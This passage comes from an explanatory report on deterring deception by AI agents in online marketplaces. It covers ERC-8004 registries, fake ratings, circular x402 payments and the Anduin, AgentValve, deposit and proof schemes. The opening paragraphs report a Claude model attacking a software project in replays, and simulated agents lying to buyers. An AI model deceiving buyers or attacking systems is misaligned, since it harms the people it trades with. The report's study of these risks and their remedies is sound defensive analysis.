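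Many commercial agents may not meet even the first condition. If a supplier starts a new copy of its agent for every negotiation, a penalty imposed on one copy won't affect the next unless someone mentions it in the new prompt. *Law at the Speed of AI* also mentions agents created for a single task, and notes that nobody yet knows whether disapproval from other agents changes what an agent does later.

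Training can make a more lasting change. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of a security incident in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. That model began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for newer Claude models. But the developer, rather than the marketplace or the injured buyer, controls training. A new version also takes time to appear, and it changes the agents of every company that uses the model, including companies that did nothing wrong.

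That leaves the owner, who can rewrite an agent's instructions or replace it the same day. If a company had written Anchor's profile and had to pay its fines, deleting the passage about conflict would probably have been the cheapest solution. No owner in the CoordX simulations lost anything when an agent was punished, so the experiment left out what may be the most effective way for a fine to work. Vallinder and Hughes' game included a rough version of it by removing the poorest half of the agents after each generation, which they compare to users replacing agents that do badly. Punishment could change the population even if the punished agents learned nothing, because their losses made their strategies less likely to survive.

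For fines to reduce lying, the marketplace has to know who the agent's owner is, and the fines have to exceed what the owner earns from lies that nobody discovers. The owner also has to respond by making the agent more honest, rather than telling it to be vaguer, like the impostors in Among Us, or to lie only to buyers that are unlikely to check.

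## Observation: online marketplaces and agent registries in use

Since the 1990s, strangers have used ratings to decide whom to trade with in online marketplaces, where sellers can make money by lying. Most studies of these marketplaces measure prices, ratings or product quality, and few check whether sellers' statements were true.

### Ratings between people

*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which an established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his own highly rated name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when he used his own name. At that rate, if a seller could keep the full price of one order without sending anything, the lost premium would outweigh the gain only after at least 13 more sales of the same size, even if every buyer learned of the fraud. The premium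 should therefore restrain a busy dealer much more than one who is about to leave the market. In a second comparison, one or two bad ratings on a new seller's record had no clear effect on what buyers would pay.

*Price, Quality, and Reputation* (Jin and Kato, 2006) came closer to measuring truthfulness. Jin and Kato bought baseball cards on eBay, had professionals grade them, and compared the grades with the sellers' claims. Buyers paid more when a seller claimed high quality, but they did not get better cards and were defrauded more often. Well-rated sellers were more likely to deal in good faith, yet the cards they delivered were no better than other sellers'. Ratings seem to have discouraged frauds that any buyer would notice, such as sending nothing, more than exaggerations that only an expert would notice.

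Nobody would have known about those exaggerations without the grading, because a marketplace's data doesn't show undetected lies. If 2% of sales lead to complaints, sellers may be lying in 2% of sales and getting caught every time, or lying in 20% and getting caught one time in ten. Someone has to check claims independently to tell the two cases apart. The same problem affects every registry and payment record for AI agents.

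Buyers may also stay silent about lies they do notice. On eBay, buyers and sellers originally rated each other, and a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. In laboratory experiments reported in *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013), reputations became more accurate, and trade more efficient, when the software hid both ratings until each side had submitted one, or when buyers could also rate sellers without being rated back. eBay introduced anonymous ratings of sellers in 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

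*Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) found that buyers' anonymous ratings of sellers then improved, especially for sellers with poor earlier ratings. Sellers did not leave eBay at a higher rate, so existing sellers had probably started to behave better. Buyers also rated anonymously whether the item matched its description, so this is some of the best field evidence that safer reporting can improve honesty as well as service.

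Ratings can also lose their meaning without any fraud. Filippas, Horton and Golden (*Reputation Inflation*, 2022) studied an online labour market where the average public rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Employers' private ratings did not rise in the same way, so better work cannot explain most of the increase. Filippas and colleagues attribute it to employers' reluctance to harm the people they rate. Software agents might not inflate ratings in this way, although the RepuNet agents' gossip was also mostly positive.

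Sellers buy other ratings. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Reviewers bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but this took more than 100 days on average, and sales rose in the meantime. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, particularly for new products, which suggests that many of the products were of low quality. These reviewers had made real purchases, so a rule that only paying customers may rate would not have stopped them.

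### How the ERC-8004 registries work

The reputation system for AI agents that researchers have studied most closely has no company like eBay or Amazon in charge. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for registries that run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. The registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on others soon afterwards. The standard defines three of them:

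- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner can transfer the token to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each is a number with optional labels, such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file of evidence.
- The validation registry is for independent checks. An agent asks a validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator records a verdict. The validator might repeat the work with its own deposit at stake, or check a cryptographic proof.

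The rule on who may rate an agent has changed in Ethereum's *ERC 8004* standard. Under one draft, an agent that accepted a task was expected to sign a permission for the client, and only clients with such a permission could rate it. This would have prevented strangers from slandering the agent, but the agent could have given permissions to its own fake clients or refused one to a client it planned to cheat.

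*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent registries now in use do not require raters to have paid or dealt with an agent. Any account can rate an agent unless it belongs to the agent's owner or an authorised operator, and the owner can get around this rule by opening another account. Raters can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible and is marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a response to a rating.

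The standard provides a simple average of the ratings and leaves it to separate services to work out which raters deserve trust. According to the draft, fake identities can inflate scores. The standard sets no penalty for lying and cannot guarantee that an agent can do what its file advertises. The validation registry could fill part of this gap, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three main blockchains by mid-May 2026.

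### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on those blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed a service. The ratings were no more solid:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
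| Accounts that wrote them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters with linked funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those raters are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The average is easy to manipulate because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Some raters entered an agent's revenue in dollars, so the average combines dollar amounts with scores out of 100.

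Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would help only a little, because most agents have few ratings. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four fake scores of 100 to reach 90, and the median agent needs only one. A rival can lower an agent's average just as cheaply. If an agent has two ratings of 95, a single zero cuts its average to 63. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received only $0.70, which was still 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

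The figures on linked funding are less certain. Xiong and colleagues linked raters whose first funds came from the same source, directly or through other accounts. One party running many accounts would produce this pattern. But Ling, Zhou and colleagues point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) that companies providing wallets for agents also fund many customers from one account, so some of the linked raters may be independent. The linked raters also did not always raise scores. Among agents that also had other ratings, they raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

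A rating may be true even without evidence of a purchase. Some labels concern whether a service is reachable or whether its code looks risky, which an automated monitor could judge honestly without buying anything. But a buyer's agent cannot easily tell such a monitor from a supplier's rival.

The registries have kept growing. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. Base had 10% of the identities but 79% of the ratings. But *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that most ratings come from ordinary accounts and that registered agents rarely interact with one another, so we can learn little from the registries about gossip between agents. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether manipulated scores caused financial losses, and we cannot tell from their data whether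 the prospect of a bad rating made any agent more honest.

### Ratings from payments

A payment costs money, but it may be no better evidence than a rating, because the payer and recipient are often linked. Many agents pay for online services through x402, a protocol that lets a program attach a small payment to each request. The payments are usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days up to June 2026. In 21% of them, which carried 54% of the value, the payer and recipient were the same account or the money provably circulated within a closed group. Another 64% of the payments stayed within a cluster of linked accounts, and only 15% went to anyone else.

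Some payments within clusters may be a wallet provider's ordinary bookkeeping, but even those are not evidence of independent customers. Inflating the count is also nearly free, because the companies that relay the payments cover the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. A supplier could therefore fake a long list of customers almost as cheaply as it could fake ratings.

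In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a score that counts only payments connected to providers the buyer already uses. They developed it at Circle Research with data on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from 157 days between March and August 2026.

Suppose Ann's agent has spent $4 at a testing laboratory and is considering a supplier it has never used. Ben's agent has spent $8 at the same laboratory and $8 with the supplier, and Cleo's agent has spent $1 with each. A standard recommendation rule just counts these two shared customers. Anduin treats each payment total as the width of a pipe and scores the supplier by how much could flow to it from Ann's agent through the laboratory and the other two customers. In the strictest version, the score is 4 because the pipe from Ann's agent to the laboratory is only 4 wide. The version that worked best widens that pipe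 to 8 because two customers connect the laboratory to the supplier, and the score is then 8.

The supplier can create fake customers and have them pay it large sums. This costs it little more than the network fees, since it gets the money back. But the fakes also have to pay the laboratory, and the supplier does not recover those payments. Ramji and colleagues prove that the supplier's score cannot exceed what its fakes spend at providers it does not control, however many fakes it creates. Under the standard rule, by contrast, a fake customer counts in full after one tiny payment to the laboratory.

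They then calculated what a simulated attacker would have to spend to move up the lists of 813 real buyers, who had together spent $41,331 in 90 days:

| Attacker's aim | Cost under the standard rule | Cost under Anduin | Anduin cost as a share of the targeted buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place with all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 | 20% |
| Top five with all 813 | $138 | $1,661 | 4% |
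| Top 25 with all 813 | $50 | $554 | 1.3% |
| First place with the largest buyer | $1.86 | $291 | 2.3% |

Manipulation is 23 times as expensive under Anduin when the attacker wants to rank first for everyone, but 11 times as expensive when the attacker only needs a place in the top 25. Lists had 381 providers on average, so the top 25 may be enough to get a buyer's attention. A supplier that could earn more than $291 by deceiving the largest buyer would still profit from the attack. The protection reduces accuracy only slightly, though. With the same settings, Anduin's top-ranked provider was the one the buyer tried next for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2% under the standard rule.

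Circle has a commercial interest in the result because it issues USDC, and a reputation system based on payments would give agents another reason to use it. The attackers were also hypothetical, and the researchers assumed that they controlled none of the buyer's current providers and got nothing of value for the money they spent with those providers. A supplier that needed laboratory tests anyway, or had arranged a secret refund with the laboratory, would pay less. The 813 buyers were only 0.6% of those in the data, because most of the others made no payments in the following month. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an account to itself, but this would not remove trade between linked accounts.

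Even a score that nobody could manipulate would measure purchases, not truthfulness. In 51% of the buyer–provider pairs, the buyer had paid only once. A buyer that discovers a lie and never returns still counts in the supplier's favour, and the system has no way to record the buyer's complaint. A supplier that invents its carbon figures improves its score with every order from a buyer that believes them. Counting the days on which a buyer paid, instead of the amount paid, predicted buyers' next choices slightly better and would give less weight to one-time customers, but it would not help with buyers that never discover the lie.

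*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits what buyers can lose instead of ranking providers. Agents state how much they trust one another with, and a payment can go ahead only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The payment reserves that trust until a satisfied buyer releases it, but a complaint uses it up permanently. As with Cheng and Friedman's flows of trust, an attacker cannot raise the limit on honest agents' losses by creating extra identities. In tests on a prototype, the limit held against up to 10,000 fake identities.

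False complaints could also use up honest agents' trust, so AgentValve lets a buyer do this damage only after it has paid honest sellers. If a chain of trust can have at most four links, each dollar the buyer pays lets it destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

However, approving a typical payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, and the average x402 payment in Jin and colleagues' data was $0.055. The method would therefore suit orders for parts much better than most of what agents now buy through x402. It also depends on buyers noticing lies, because a buyer who is deceived but satisfied releases the trust, and the supplier can use it again.

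### Who stands behind an agent

A bad rating or a fine deters an owner only if the owner cannot easily replace the agent's identity. ERC-8004 ties an agent to whichever account holds its token, and that account need not belong to a named company. Owners registered nearly half of all agents on Ethereum in batches of up to 182 per transaction, so spare identities are easy to obtain. An owner could also buy a token with good ratings, because the ratings stay with the token.

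*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes combining an agent's records from several blockchains and making penalties permanent, so that an agent penalized on one blockchain could not erase the penalty by cutting its link to that blockchain. This helps only as long as the owner keeps the combined identity.

An agent may also change while keeping the same name. In the forum discussion *ERC-8004*, a developer pointed out that the identity does not include the agent's language model, so an owner could build up a record with an honest model and then switch to another. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable link between the agent's code, its blockchain identity and the user responsible for it, but so far there are only a prototype and simulations. The link to the code would show buyers that an agent had changed. The link to the user is more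 important for sanctions, because the user can always change the code.

A marketplace could go further and admit only agents tied to registered companies. It could then keep one record for all of an owner's agents, and a deceived buyer would know whom to sue, so a supplier that lied would find it harder to escape the consequences. However, someone would have to check the documents, and small or new suppliers may find it harder to join. Ramji and colleagues note that such credentials establish who a provider is, not how good its service is.

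### Deposits and proofs

A deposit can deter lying even if the marketplace does not know who owns the supplier agent. The agent pays the deposit before the deal and loses it if someone proves the agent lied. If a lie earns 10 and buyers discover half of all lies, the deposit must be at least 20. Unlike reputation, a deposit works as well on the last order as on the first, because it does not depend on the agent expecting future business.

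Mistaken verdicts make deposits expensive for honest suppliers. If 5% of honest deals end with the supplier wrongly losing its deposit, the deposit has to be 22.2 to deter lying, and an honest supplier loses an average of 1.1 per deal. That is more than half of the 2 that a trusted deal earned in the earlier example. The marketplace also has to hold the deposit until a lie would have been discovered, which could take years for a claim about the supplier's finances.

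Marketplaces could require smaller deposits from suppliers with relevant records. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of two agents that apply to audit a program's security. One has fixed bugs in 500 programs, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security audits. The other has completed 30 audits that experts reviewed. The proposed system would ignore the bug fixes and either reject the first agent or require a larger deposit from it. Xia and Wang showed that one fabricated success was enough to misuse a record from other tasks. The system could prevent this, but Chishti and colleagues have not tested it.

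For some computations, software can decide who forfeits a deposit. AgentChain's developers described one way to do this in the *ERC-8004* forum discussion. An agent locks a deposit and submits the result of a computation, which anyone can challenge within a set period. If someone does, the software divides the computation into parts, finds where the two sides first disagree, and divides that part again. After 11 rounds, it can narrow four billion steps down to one, which is small enough to check directly. The loser forfeits its deposit to the winner. The same method could establish whether a supplier had added up its emissions correctly, but not whether the meter readings were genuine.

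CCTI aims to cover the readings as well. It announced a £2.4 million grant in November 2026 and has not yet published results. Its plan has two steps:

1. Cryptographic attestations link each piece of data to its source, such as a meter in the supplier's factory.
2. The supplier's agent combines the data into a proof that a claim is true, for example that emissions per part are below a certain level.

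Where this is feasible, the buyer's agent can check the proof before ordering, so for that claim it does not need to trust the supplier or rely on other buyers' reports, a judge or the prospect of future business. It does have to trust the meter and whoever installed it. If the factory has two furnaces and only one has a meter, a valid proof about the metered furnace could still mislead the buyer about the factory's emissions. If the supplier promises in January to reserve March production, there is nothing to prove yet, so the buyer still needs a deposit, a binding contract or a supplier with a reputation to protect.
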